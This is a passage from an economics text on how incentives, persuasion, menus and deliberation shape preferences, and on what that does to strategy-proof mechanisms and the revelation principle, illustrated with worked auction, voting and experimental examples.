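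In the model, moral satisfaction changes in proportion to the subsidy, but people may also react to the mere fact of being paid. *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences* (Hwang and Bowles, 2014) adds this "categorical" effect to the "marginal" one that λ describes. Suppose any payment reduces the citizen's moral satisfaction by 3, whatever its size. The gap then grows from 6 to 9, so the planner has to pay 9, and a payment of less than 3 leaves the citizen less willing to train than no payment would.

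### What the experiments found

The published version of *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveys fifty experiments and finds that crowding out is common and crowding in is less so. Most of these experiments can't measure crowding out directly, because they don't establish how purely self-interested people would have responded to the incentive. They can detect it only when it is strong enough to make the incentive backfire.

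An experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala (2008) is an exception. In it, 192 German students played a game in teams, each choosing a contribution between 0 and 120. In some teams the highest contributor received a bonus of 12 or 60, which the team itself paid for. Bowles and Polanía Reyes compare the students' choices with what a self-interested player would contribute at each bonus, which can be calculated from the rules of the game.

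| Bonus | Self-interested contribution | Expected if motives are separable | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| 12 | 30 | 42 | 38 |
| 60 | 50 | 62 | 53 |

Without a bonus, students contributed 12 more than self-interest required. With the large bonus, they contributed only 3 more, a difference that was not statistically significant. The large bonus raised contributions from 37 to 53, but mostly by replacing goodwill with self-interest, which the increase alone would not reveal.

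Bowles and Polanía Reyes estimate that each extra unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31, compared with 0.42 if motives had been separable. They also estimate that the mere presence of a bonus removed about a fifth of the students' goodwill. The second estimate is less certain because it comes from extending a straight line through the results for the two bonuses back to a bonus of zero. Contributions with the small bonus did not differ significantly from those with none.

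The best-known case of an incentive that backfired comes from day-care centres in Haifa. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten centres over 20 weeks (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness there roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

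Bowles and Hwang cite Haifa as a case of strong crowding out, with λ below −1. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. But parents also hadn't known how a centre would react if they kept coming late, and they may have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. In that case, the fine changed their beliefs, but they may still have cared about the teachers as much as before.

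People also draw conclusions from an incentive about whoever introduced it. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003), an "investor" sent money to a "trustee", asked for a certain amount back, and could threaten a fine if the trustee returned less. The threat reduced repayments by 38 per cent when the request would have given the investor most of the gains, but by a statistically insignificant 8 per cent when it would have left both players with a substantial share. The threat was apparently most harmful when it looked like a way to enforce a greedy demand. About a third of the investors chose not to threaten a fine, and they earned 50 per cent more than those who threatened one.

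Incentives can also strengthen moral motives. In an experiment by Juan Camilo Cárdenas (2004), rural Colombians decided how much to take from a shared resource, as villagers do with a forest. A self-interested player would have taken 8 units, but participants took 4.5 on average when there was no fine. A small fine for overuse, with a one-in-five chance of inspection, reduced this to 2.7, and a fine more than three times as large reduced it only to 2.3. Because the size of the fine mattered so little, Cárdenas concluded that the fine had worked mainly by alerting people to the common interest.

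Later research found some of the harmful effects weaker than they first appeared. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, "employees" chose how much to produce at their own expense for an "employer", who could either trust them or set a minimum. Employees produced less when the employer set a minimum, and most saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. They too found that control had hidden costs, but these were usually too small to make it counterproductive.

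The evidence on Titmuss's own example, blood donation, is also mixed. In a Swedish study by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008), an offer of about $7 reduced the share of women willing to become blood donors from 52 to 30 per cent, but had no such effect on men. In *Science* in 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of actual donation and found that nearly all the rewards tested had increased it. So payment can weaken moral motives, but this doesn't usually seem to outweigh its direct effect.

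### Temporary framing and lasting change

An incentive might make people act on different motives only while it is in force, or it might leave them with different motives afterwards. Hwang and Bowles suggest testing which has happened by putting people who are used to Irlenbusch and Ruchala's large bonus in a game without one. If they contribute 37, like the students who never had a bonus, then the bonus had only a temporary effect. If they contribute 25, it has made them self-interested.

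There is good evidence that incentives can alter motives temporarily. Researchers in 15 societies had people divide a sum of money with a passive recipient, either with or without an onlooker who could pay to fine them. Allocations were significantly higher with the onlooker in only two societies, and significantly lower in four. Without the onlooker, people who belonged to a world religion gave 23 per cent more than those who didn't. With the onlooker, the effect of religion was a tenth as large among the same people, though their faith presumably hadn't changed between games. Bowles and Polanía Reyes suggest that the possibility of a fine made religion's moral teachings seem irrelevant.

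Evidence of lasting effects is harder to obtain. In an experiment by Josef Falkinger and colleagues (2000), people who had previously played under an incentive scheme contributed 26 per cent less to a public good than people who never had. In Haifa, lateness stayed high for the last few weeks of the study. Both results show that an effect can outlast the incentive that caused it, but neither shows that it lasts for years. Bowles and Polanía Reyes compare adopting new preferences to acquiring an accent, which is slow, happens mostly early in life and depends on the people around you. An experiment lasting a few hours can hardly detect such a slow change.

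A designer who regrets an incentive can undo a temporary effect on people's motives by withdrawing it. If the effect lasts, people enter the next mechanism with different types, and their honest reports will reflect that change.

### Preferences that depend on the menu

The employees in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment violated a standard condition of rational choice called contraction consistency. It requires that if you choose an option from a large menu, you also choose it from any smaller menu that still includes it. Suppose an employee would produce 30 if trusted but produces 10 when the employer sets a minimum of 10. The minimum removes only the options below 10, so the employee could still choose 30 but no longer does.

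Behaviour like this threatens the revelation principle, according to which a designer loses nothing by considering only direct mechanisms in which people report their types honestly. The proof takes any mechanism, removes the actions that no type chooses, and replaces each remaining action with a report of the type that chooses it. Removing unused actions makes no difference to people with ordinary preferences, but it can change what people choose if their preferences depend on which actions are available.

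Regret provides a simple example. Suppose a cooperative offers a grower three contracts whose value depends on whether a shop reports weak or strong demand. The grower doesn't know which the shop will report, or how likely each is. A contract's regret at a given level of demand is how much less it pays than the best of the three would have paid. A grower who follows the minimax-regret rule chooses the contract whose largest possible regret is smallest.

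| Contract | Weak demand | Strong demand | Largest regret with all three | Largest regret without expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Standard | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Expansion | 0 | 10 | 8 | not offered |

The grower chooses the standard contract when all three are on offer. If the expansion contract is removed, the guaranteed contract becomes the better choice, even though the grower didn't want the expansion contract. The guaranteed contract's weakness was how much less it paid than the expansion contract when demand was strong, and that comparison no longer applies.

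Suppose there are two types of grower. Flexible growers have the payoffs in the table, while small growers can fulfil only the guaranteed contract. The cooperative wants flexible growers to have the standard contract and small growers to have the guaranteed one. If it offers all three contracts, both types choose the one it wants them to have. But if it asks growers for their type and assigns the contracts itself, no report leads to the expansion contract. A flexible grower is then choosing between only the other two, and claims to be small to get the guaranteed contract. The three-contract menu therefore achieves a result that no direct mechanism in which growers report their type honestly can achieve.

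*Menu-dependent preferences and revelation principle* (Saran, 2011) identifies the set of preferences for which the revelation principle holds when preferences may depend on the menu. Saran proves that a condition weaker than contraction consistency is enough for a preference to belong to this set, and that minimax-regret preferences can fall outside it. According to *Behavioral Implementation* (de Clippel, 2012), the result concerns people with incomplete information whose options, like the grower's contracts, have consequences that depend on an unknown state. It requires only that the desired outcome be one of the possible equilibria.

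Rubbini (2024), in *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations*, summarizes Saran as showing that the revelation principle holds only for preferences that don't depend on the menu. That is slightly too strict, since Saran's weaker condition allows some dependence. Rubbini proves that the principle holds when the way people play meets three conditions. The most demanding is that removing actions nobody takes must not disturb the way people were playing.

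The revelation principle can also fail without regret, for people who weigh gains, losses and probabilities in the ways psychologists have observed, according to *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021). Caution alone doesn't cause the problem, because people who choose the option with the best worst-case expected payoff rank any two options the same way whatever else is available, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes.

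*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable further option. A designer can therefore change what people choose by adding an option nobody will pick, and may do so without realizing it. It also means that when preferences depend on the menu, a result may be achievable even if no honest direct mechanism achieves it. De Clippel finds "augmented" revelation mechanisms, which let people send other messages besides reporting their type, useful in such cases. The cooperative could keep its direct mechanism if it also let growers request the expansion contract.

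### Bargaining that changes what things seem worth

Trading can also change how much people think something is worth to them. *Market design with endogenous preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2007) studies a market with one seller and one buyer, whose preferences are "endogenous", meaning that they depend on the institution in which the two trade. In the model, bargaining can lead both sides to perceive their own valuations differently than they would outside the negotiation.

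Such distortions might take hold because they can get a person a better price. Suppose a seller values a house at 40, a buyer values it at 100, and they set the price halfway between the values they feel, at 70. If the seller comes to feel that the house is worth 60, the price rises to 80, and she gains 40 instead of 30. The buyer benefits in the same way from feeling that it is worth less. But if the true values are 55 and 70, and each side's feeling is off by 20 in its own favour, the seller wants at least 75 and the buyer will pay at most 50, so they don't trade, though both would have gained.

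In *Market design with endogenous preferences*, Heifetz and colleagues then consider reforms that take effect before, during or after the negotiation, and show that these reforms can greatly alter the distortions. Many of them resemble familiar remedies for ordinary market failures. But Heifetz and colleagues warn that reformers need to understand how the market's structure produces a given bias before trying to correct it. The analysis starts from a single kind of market, so its results may not apply to others.

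A strategy-proof rule would remove the advantage of this kind of self-deception. Suppose an outsider fixes the price at 65 and each side can only accept or refuse. A seller whose true value is 55 gains 10 by accepting. If she has come to feel that the house is worth 75, she refuses and loses that gain. Under any strategy-proof rule, a change in her type cannot get her a better outcome by her original standards. Preferences may still shift during a negotiation for other reasons.

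In some two-sided markets, each side's actions directly change what the other side wants. Antler (2015), in *Two-Sided Matching with Endogenous Preferences*, studies this effect in markets such as those that match doctors with hospitals, where a hospital might like a doctor more for having ranked it first. Mechanisms designed to produce stable matches, in which no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than their assigned partners, can then produce unstable ones. Antler shows that a slight change to the usual mechanism restores stability if preferences respond to one another in a suitably reciprocal way.

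### The liberal trilemma

If incentives can weaken the motives that institutions depend on, a government might want to protect or cultivate those motives. Many liberals would object that the state should not favour some preferences over others. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), Samuel Bowles argues that where contracts can't cover everything that matters, institutions can't in general combine this neutrality with both efficiency and voluntary participation. He calls this the liberal trilemma.

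A theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 shows how these aims can conflict. It concerns a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation. Suppose the seller values a painting at 0 or 80 and the buyer values it at 20 or 100, with all four combinations equally likely. An efficient rule lets them trade unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. The gains from trade in the four cases are 20, 100, 20 and 0, which average 35.

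These gains are too small to keep both sides honest. A buyer who values the painting at 20 must expect at least to break even, or he won't take part, and an efficient rule gives him the painting half the time. A buyer who values it at 100 could also report 20, and would then be 80 better off than the first buyer each time he got the painting, so he can expect at least 40 from lying. He must expect at least as much from honesty, which means buyers must expect at least 20 on average over both types. By the same reasoning, a seller who values the painting at 0 must also expect at least 40, so sellers must expect at least 20 on average. Together the two sides must expect at least 40, which is more than the 35 available.

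The shortfall of 5 disappears if the designer gives up any one of Bowles's three aims:

- With compulsory participation, the designer can charge each side a fee of 2.5, even though some participants would then rather have stayed away.
- Without full efficiency, a fixed price of 90 keeps both sides honest and willing, but misses the trade between a seller at 0 and a buyer at 20.
- Without neutrality, the designer can rely on traders who dislike lying. If a lie costs each of them 5 in guilt, honesty need only bring them 35 instead of 40, and the gains are just large enough.

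The third solution depends on a motive that the designer's other policies could crowd out. If traders' guilt fell from 5 to 3, the rule would again be short of money. David Hume advised in 1742 that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave, though he admitted this was false. Bowles and Hwang cite the economist Bruno Frey's reply that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves. They recommend policies that also cultivate public-spirited motives, which means giving up strict neutrality.

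The trilemma doesn't always arise. Ann and Ben's second-price auction was efficient and voluntary without needing moral motives from either of them, because only the bidders had private valuations and the seller was willing to accept whatever price resulted. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem requires private information on both sides and enough overlap between the possible valuations that trade is sometimes a mistake. It also assumes there is no outside subsidy, so a government willing to contribute 5 on average could achieve all three aims in the painting example.

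## What truthfulness guarantees when the designer can change preferences

The seller in Ann and Ben's auction never relied on their moral motives, so no payment could crowd those motives out, but she could still try to change what they are willing to pay. Ann values the painting at 100 and Ben values it at 80, so without interference Ann wins and pays 80. Suppose the seller persuades Ben before the sale to value the painting at 95. Bidding his true value is still his best strategy, so he bids 95. Ann bids 100, wins, and pays 95. Her preferences haven't changed, but 15 of the 20 she would have gained has gone to the seller.

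A seller could get the same price by fraud, by planting an accomplice to bid 95. Here, though, both bidders bid what they would actually pay, and an auditor who checked the bids would find nothing wrong.

If the seller persuades Ben to value the painting at 120, he wins and pays Ann's bid of 100. He gains 20 by his new value but loses 20 by his old one. The seller could instead help Ann by talking Ben down to 50, which would save her 30.

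Votes work the same way. The garden committee's ideal amounts are $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and the median rule selects $40,000. If the chair persuades the member who wants $40,000 to want $60,000, the outcome moves to $60,000. The member who wanted $60,000 all along could not have achieved this by misreporting. The member who wanted $40,000 could have, by reporting $60,000, but had no wish to until the chair changed what they wanted. Strategy-proof rules leave people able to change outcomes by misreporting, and rely on their not wanting a worse outcome for themselves.

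A chair who can change any one member's mind by any amount can get any outcome from 30 to 60. Changing two minds widens the range to 20–80, and changing three allows any outcome.

### Every outcome within reach

The general point behind these examples is this reference's own derivation. Write T for the present profile and R(T) for the set of reachable profiles, meaning those that the designer can bring about by influence, together with T itself. Suppose the mechanism f is strategy-proof on a domain that contains all of them. Then the designer can obtain every outcome in the set

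{ f(S) : S in R(T) }

with everyone reporting truthfully. To get the outcome f(S), the designer moves the participants to S. Honesty is each participant's best policy there, because S lies in the domain, and honest reports at S produce f(S).

If the designer has no influence on preferences, the set of outcomes they can bring about contains only f(T), the outcome the rule selects given what participants want now. If the designer can bring about any preference profile, the set contains every outcome the rule ever produces. The designer, who is not a participant, then always gets their way. The rule still need not be dictatorial in Gibbard and Satterthwaite's sense, which requires a participant who always gets their way.

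Changing the committee members' preferences has no effect on a rule that always spends $40,000 on the garden, but such a rule ignores what the committee wants. Under any rule that does take preferences into account, someone who can change those preferences can influence the outcome.

The designer needs some knowledge to pick the best outcome in the set. A chair who doesn't know which member holds the median position might persuade the member at 80 to want 100, which wouldn't change the outcome. If the chair can persuade everyone to want 60, however, he or she doesn't need to know anyone's original position.

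### What honest reports are good for

How far this undermines strategy-proofness depends on why honest reports are valuable in the first place. The argument against relying on the guarantee runs as follows:

1. A strategy-proof rule makes honesty the best policy at every type in its domain, so honesty remains the best policy after any influence that keeps types within the domain.
2. The point of honest reporting is to make outcomes answer to what people want, where they came to want it independently of the designer.
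3. Influence removes that independence.
4. So a rule can remain strategy-proof after losing what made strategy-proofness worth having.

Premise 1 follows from the definition, but influence may also give people preferences outside the domain. If the seller makes Ben resent Ann and lets him know that she will bid 100, he may bid 95 out of spite while still valuing the painting at 80. Ann then pays 95, as she did when Ben had come to like the painting more. The auction theorem no longer applies to Ben if he bids out of spite, though it did when he liked the painting more, and Ann can't tell from the price which has happened.

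Premise 2 leaves out some of the benefits of honest reporting. In a strategy-proof auction, bidders don't have to study their rivals or hire advisers, and people who are bad at strategy don't lose out to people who are good at it. Bidders keep these benefits even when their preferences have been influenced. When Ann paid 95, she still didn't have to guess what Ben would bid. Honest reports can also help expose influence. If Ben bids 80 in one second-price auction and 95 for a similar painting a month later, his valuation has probably changed. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, he might only have changed his tactics. The conclusion should therefore be that influence can remove a large part of the guarantee's value, but not all of it.

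Premise 2 requires that people's wants be independent only of the designer, who has a stake in the outcome and knows how the rule turns reports into results. The premise can hold even if everyone's wants depend on other people, as Ben's taste in paintings depends on his parents, teachers and friends. A teacher who taught Ben to love landscapes thirty years ago wasn't trying to raise the price at this sale. The distinction is harder to draw for a government that runs both the schools and the elections.

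Premise 3 is too strong if the influence is weak. If the seller can shift each bidder's value by at most 5, the price rises by at most 5, and Ann still wins because she is 20 ahead. Under the median rule, if no member's ideal moves by more than $5,000, the outcome doesn't either. Majority voting between two options lacks this stability. If 501 people favour a bridge, 500 favour a ferry, and one of the 501 is almost indifferent, a slight nudge to that person reverses the decision.

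Premise 3 also seems too strong if the influence is true information. If Ben raises his bid because the seller showed him proof that the painting is by a better artist than he thought, the outcome arguably fits what he wants better than before, although the seller still chose which facts to show him.

### Wu's adjustable types

A designer who has announced a rule must accept whatever outcome it produces. Wu (2018), in *Generalizing mechanism design theory to a case where agents’ types are adjustable*, calls this a dilemma and proposes that the designer keep the rule and change the agents’ types instead.

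Wu (2023), in *Constructing a type-adjustable mechanism to obtain Pareto-optimal outcomes*, develops the idea further. Each participant starts with an initial type θ. The designer chooses a control factor c, the amount spent on influence such as an advertisement or a training course. The participant's adjusted type is μ(θ, c), with μ(θ, 0) = θ, so types stay the same if the designer spends nothing. After the designer chooses c and announces the rule, the types change, and the participants then act on their adjusted types.

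Wu's main example is a first-price auction with two bidders, whose initial values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Take the unit to be a thousand dollars. Influence multiplies each value by the same factor:

adjusted value = (1 + β√c) × initial value,

where β measures how susceptible the bidders are. Each bidder's best response to a rival who bids half of their adjusted value is to do the same. The seller then expects to receive (1 + β√c)/3 and spends c, so her best budget is β²/36.

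If β is 3, she spends $250 and multiplies every value by 2.5. A bidder who initially valued the item at $800 now values it at $2,000 and bids $1,000. If he wins, he gains $1,000 by his adjusted value and loses $200 by his initial one.

Wu measures participants' gains by their adjusted types. The table shows how much the results depend on that choice. Its second row describes the traditional auction that is best for the seller, in which she refuses bids below $500.

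| Auction | Seller's average profit | Each bidder's average gain, by values when bidding | Each bidder's average gain, by initial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | $333 | $167 | $167 |
| No influence, best minimum price | $417 | $83 | $83 |
| Influence with β = 3 | $583 | $417 | −$83 |

Everyone prefers the auction with influence if outcomes are judged by adjusted values. But the influence adds no value by the initial measure, because the same person wins as in the ordinary first-price auction. The winner pays $500 more on average, and the seller spends half of that on persuasion.

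Wu concludes that the seller and the bidders all do better than in the best traditional auction once β exceeds about 3.67. That threshold is too high, because the calculation subtracts a bidder's average payment from his value as if he always won. With the correct figure of $83 for each bidder, everyone does better by Wu's standard once β exceeds √3, or about 1.73. But judged by their initial values, the bidders do worse than in the traditional auction above that same threshold. So when β exceeds √3, whether influence benefits everyone or only the seller, at the bidders' expense, depends on which values one uses.

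Wu also revises the revelation principle. In a first-price auction, a bidder's best bid depends on what he expects of his rivals, and the designer's influence changes the rivals too. Wu therefore argues in the 2018 paper that the traditional notion of Bayesian incentive compatibility does not carry over to settings with such influence. The revised principle is in effect the usual one, applied to people as they are after the designer makes her best choice of c. Strategy-proof rules need no such revision as long as the adjusted types stay within the domain, because honesty under these rules doesn't depend on expectations about anyone else.

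The model makes strong assumptions about what people know. *A type-adjustable mechanism where the designer may obtain more payoffs* (Wu 2022) assumes that the designer knows how each participant's type will respond to influence. In the 2023 version, the type function is common knowledge, so the bidders know it too. Ben would know that an advertisement would raise his value from 80 to 120, and roughly what it would do to Ann. Someone who knew this might avoid the advertisement. With β at 3, a bidder who judged by his initial values and could decide in advance would stay away from the auction, since he would expect to lose $83. Wu's bidders don't have that choice, because their types change before they act. Outside the model, a designer may well understand its own influence much better than the people it affects.

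### Advertising, judged by old tastes and new

Economists who study advertising have long faced the same choice of standard. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman looked for a conclusion that would hold whether they used consumers' tastes from before or after the advertising. They found that markets produce too much taste-changing advertising, even when it is judged by the tastes it creates and the resulting monopoly profits are counted as a benefit to society.

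In Ann's auction, for example, the seller gains 15 by raising Ben's valuation from 80 to 95, so she would spend up to 15 on the campaign. But Ann wins the painting and values it at 100 with or without the campaign. The campaign only transfers money from Ann to the seller, so whatever it costs is wasted, whether judged by Ben's old tastes or his new ones.

Raising Ben's valuation to 120 is different because the painting then changes hands. By the new tastes, it goes from someone who values it at 100 to someone who values it at 120. If the campaign cost 15, society would gain 5. Shapiro (1980) made this kind of objection in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the original article. Dixit and Norman had assumed that goods were already in the right hands according to the tastes that advertising would create. With more than one consumer this is generally false, so advertising can bring gains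 that they left out. By the old tastes, the painting has gone from someone who values it at 100 to someone who values it at 80, so society has lost 20 plus the cost of the campaign.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy rejected the premise that advertising changes tastes. Their 1993 article, reprinted alongside Dixit and Norman's in *The economics of advertising* (2001), treats an advertisement as something people consume together with the product, like music with a meal. It extends Stigler and Becker's earlier argument, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, that economists should explain changes in behaviour without assuming changes in taste. On this view, Ben always valued the painting at 80 without the advertisement and at 120 with it. His tastes did not change, so there is no conflict between old and new ones.

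Even with fixed tastes, advertising can make people worse off. Suppose the advertisement makes owning the painting more enjoyable, so that having it is now worth 120 to Ben and going without is still worth 0. He pays 100 and ends up 20 better off than if he had never seen the advertisement. Suppose instead that owning the painting is still worth 80, but the advertisement makes going without it feel like a loss of 40. The difference is again 120, so Ben makes the same bid and pays the same 100, but he ends up at −20 rather than the 0 he would have had without the advertisement. Becker and Murphy allow for both possibilities, which is why their title describes advertising "as a good or bad". An honest bid measures only the difference between having the painting and going without, so no one can tell from the auction which of the two has happened.

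Becker and Murphy's approach changes how we judge the result, but not how much control the seller has over it. She still decides whether Ben sees the advertisement, and she can still obtain any outcome the rule assigns to bids she can bring about.

### Changing beliefs and leaving tastes alone

A seller can also influence bids by deciding what bidders know. Suppose Ann and Ben are bidding on a different painting. Each is equally likely to love it, and value it at 100, or merely to like it, and value it at 40, but neither will know which until they see it properly. If the seller keeps it covered, each bids their average value of 70, so she receives 70. If she shows it to both, the price is 100 when both love it, which happens a quarter of the time, and 40 otherwise, for an average of 55. She earns more by keeping it covered, but the painting may then go to someone who only likes it when the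 other bidder would have loved it. This lowers the winner's average value from 85 to 70.

She can do even better by showing it only to Ann. She offers it to Ann for just under 100 and, if Ann declines, to Ben for just under 70. Her average revenue is then almost 85, and 85 is all the value available. Both bidders answer honestly, but together they gain almost nothing.

Dirk Bergemann and Martin Pesendorfer studied this problem in 2007 for a seller who chooses both the auction and how precisely each bidder learns their own value. As Wu summarizes their result, the seller does best by dividing each bidder's possible values into a finite number of bands, letting the bidder learn only which band applies, and using different bands for different bidders. Péter Eső and Balázs Szentes showed in the same year that a seller who can charge bidders before informing them should reveal everything. In the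 example, she could charge each bidder 15 to enter, show the painting to both and run a second-price auction. She would again make 85 on average, including the entry fees. The painting would always go to someone who valued it most, but the bidders would still gain nothing on average.

In all these cases, the seller changes the bidders' beliefs but not their tastes, so we can judge her against what the bidders would have wanted had they seen the painting. There is no equally obvious standard when someone changes Ben's taste.

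People who reason well are also harder to influence through their beliefs, but they can still be influenced. In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of Bayesian persuasion, a sender decides in advance how the information they reveal will depend on the facts, and a receiver who knows this draws the correct conclusions. The numbers in their best-known example, about a prosecutor and a judge, also work for a vote. Residents think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new stadium would pay for itself, and they will approve it if that chance is at least 50 per cent. The council commissions a study that is certain to be favourable if the stadium would pay for itself and has a three-in-seven chance of being favourable if it would not. The study is favourable 60 per cent of the time, and half of the favourable results are correct. Residents therefore approve the stadium twice as often as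 it would pay for itself, even though they understand the study perfectly and vote honestly.

The council can't do better than this, because the residents' beliefs after an honest study must average out to where they started. They put the probability at 50 per cent in six cases out of ten and at zero in the other four, which averages to their original 30 per cent.

Wu's type function breaks this rule. It always raises every bidder's value by the same factor, and bidders know this in advance. If Ben knew that true information was bound to raise his estimate of the painting's worth, he would already have raised it. So Wu's function can't describe how information affects bidders who reason correctly, unless the information is something like a training course that makes the item more useful to them. Earlier models' treatment of public information as random, which Wu considers a shortcoming, is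 what limits a persuader who can change only beliefs. That limit doesn't apply to changes in taste, or to the beliefs of people who don't ask why the council chose that particular study.

### When discussion makes honest voting possible

Influence can also help strategy-proof rules work. The median rule needs single-peaked preferences, and majority voting can break down without them. Suppose a third of a town ranks its energy options coal, gas, wind; another third ranks them gas, wind, coal; and the rest rank them wind, coal, gas. Two-thirds then prefer coal to gas, two-thirds gas to wind, and two-thirds wind to coal, so whichever option wins, a majority would rather have another. John Dryzek and Christian List argue in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that public discussion can create the conditions for meaningful collective choice.

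*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) describes how this might happen. People first come to see the decision in terms of one issue, such as the trade-off between cost and the environment. They then agree on how the options line up on that issue, with coal cheap and dirty, wind clean and expensive, and gas in between. Finally, each person's preferences become single-peaked along that line. The residents still disagree about which option to choose, but they agree on what the issue is, which List calls a "meta-consensus".

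List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from nine Deliberative Polls. In these polls, a random sample of the public answers questions, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning competing experts, and then answers the questions again. For each of thirteen issues, the researchers found the left-to-right ordering of the options on which the most participants had single-peaked preferences, and measured the share who did.

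That share rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.134 on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention and barely changed (−0.006) on the three prominent ones. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was in New Haven, on how far neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. Single-peakedness rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among those who knew less, which suggests that participants were doing more than copying politicians. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, so people were not simply coming to agree.

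The theorem about the median rule requires everyone's preferences to be single-peaked, and none of these groups became perfectly so. But strategy-proofness applies to each person separately. Under the median rule, anyone whose own preferences are single-peaked is guaranteed to do best by reporting them honestly, whatever the others report. If New Haven had used the rule with the ordering that fitted best, this guarantee would have covered about 52 per cent of participants before the discussion and 80 per cent after it.

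Discussion doesn't always help. In computer simulations reported in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), deliberation tended to make group preferences incoherent when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Discussion can also move the opportunity for manipulation to an earlier stage. List reports a theorem about procedures that turn people's initial rankings of three or more options into new ones. Suppose such a procedure accepts any initial rankings, produces coherent new ones, preserves unanimous agreement and takes some account of the initial rankings. Suppose the new ranking of any two options also depends only on the old rankings of those two, which prevents people from gaining by misrepresenting their views during the discussion. The only procedure that meets all these conditions leaves everyone's preferences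 unchanged. List thinks the last condition is probably too strict, because good discussion connects one option with another. But without it, residents who vote honestly may have had reason to mislead the group during the earlier discussion.

Discussion also changes results. In the polls that List and colleagues studied, the option that could beat every other in a majority vote changed on eight of the thirteen issues. Before a weekend of discussion on whether Australia should become a republic, 170 participants most wanted a directly elected president and 69 wanted one appointed by parliament. Afterwards, 67 wanted direct election and 209 wanted appointment by parliament. Australian voters rejected the parliamentary model in the 1999 referendum. Whoever organizes such a weekend has influence, in the sense used here, and may have a stake in the result. Texas electric utilities commissioned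 six of the nine polls to ask how they should meet demand for electricity.

An organizer could exploit this without changing anyone's first choice. Suppose two residents most want coal, one wants gas and two want wind. If the discussion centres on pollution, the options line up as coal, gas, wind, and the median resident wants gas. Now suppose the town would import its gas and some of its coal. If the discussion centres on dependence on imports, the options line up as gas, coal, wind, and the median resident wants coal. An issue that put wind in the middle would make wind the winner. Each time, preferences are single-peaked and everyone has reason to vote honestly, but the organizer has decided the outcome by choosing the issue. The political scientist William Riker considered introducing new issues one of the main forms of political manipulation.

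Organizers of Deliberative Polls try to prevent this with balanced briefing materials, experts from opposing sides and moderators trained not to steer the group. These precautions seem to work fairly well. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 such polls and found that groups did not routinely become more uniform, become more extreme or give in to their more advantaged members. It also found that these effects depend on how the organizers design the discussion.

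AI systems have begun to do some of the organizers' work. *Habermolt* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. The machine drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground, and participants in a large British study preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Such ratings show that people liked the statements, but each of the five residents above could like a statement that framed their choice around pollution just as much as one that framed it around imports.

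## Repeated mechanisms in which today's outcome changes tomorrow's preferences

The sellers, councils and organizers in these examples influenced people's preferences before they reported them. When a mechanism runs more than once, its outcomes can also change preferences between rounds, even if nobody intends it. Someone who wins the use of a holiday flat one summer may grow attached to it and pay more for it the next. So even if each round is strategy-proof on its own, reporting honestly in every round can be a poor policy overall.

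Suppose Cara and Dan both want to use the same rowing boat, and its owner sells its use for June in one second-price auction and for July in another. Dan values each month at 60. Cara values each month at 50, but if she has the boat in June, she will get into the habit of rowing and value July at 100.

If both always bid what the month on sale is worth to them, Dan wins twice, paying 50 each time, and Cara gains nothing. If Cara instead bids 70 in June, she wins and pays 60 for a month worth 50 to her, losing 10. In July she bids her true value of 100, pays 60 again and gains 40, so overbidding in June leaves her 30 ahead overall.

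The theorem about second-price auctions still holds for each auction taken alone, but winning in June also affects what Cara gains in July. Winning in June is worth 90 to her, 50 for the month itself and 40 for her gain in July. The 40 depends on how much Dan will value July. If he were going to value it at 95, she would gain only 5 in July, and outbidding him in June would be a mistake. So she has to predict a rival's future value, which she would not have to do in a single strategy-proof auction.

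Dan also has reason to look ahead. If he wins June, Cara never acquires the habit and he can get July for 50, a gain of 10, so winning June is worth 70 to him. If both look ahead, he bids 70, she bids 90, and she wins June for 70.

### Charging people for their effect on later rounds

Dynamic mechanism design studies rules for sequences of decisions in which people's private information changes along the way. In the model of Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, each participant's next type depends on their current type and the current outcome, with probabilities that everyone knows. In every round, participants report their current types. The planner works out which plan for all the remaining rounds has the greatest total value, and carries out the part of it that concerns the current round. The planner also works out what would be best for the others if a given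 participant were absent, and charges that participant for the difference:

payment = loss to the others this round + δ × expected loss to the others later from this round's choice,

where δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Each participant ends up with exactly what their presence adds to the total value. Since honest reports let the planner maximize that total, nobody can gain by misreporting when the others are honest.

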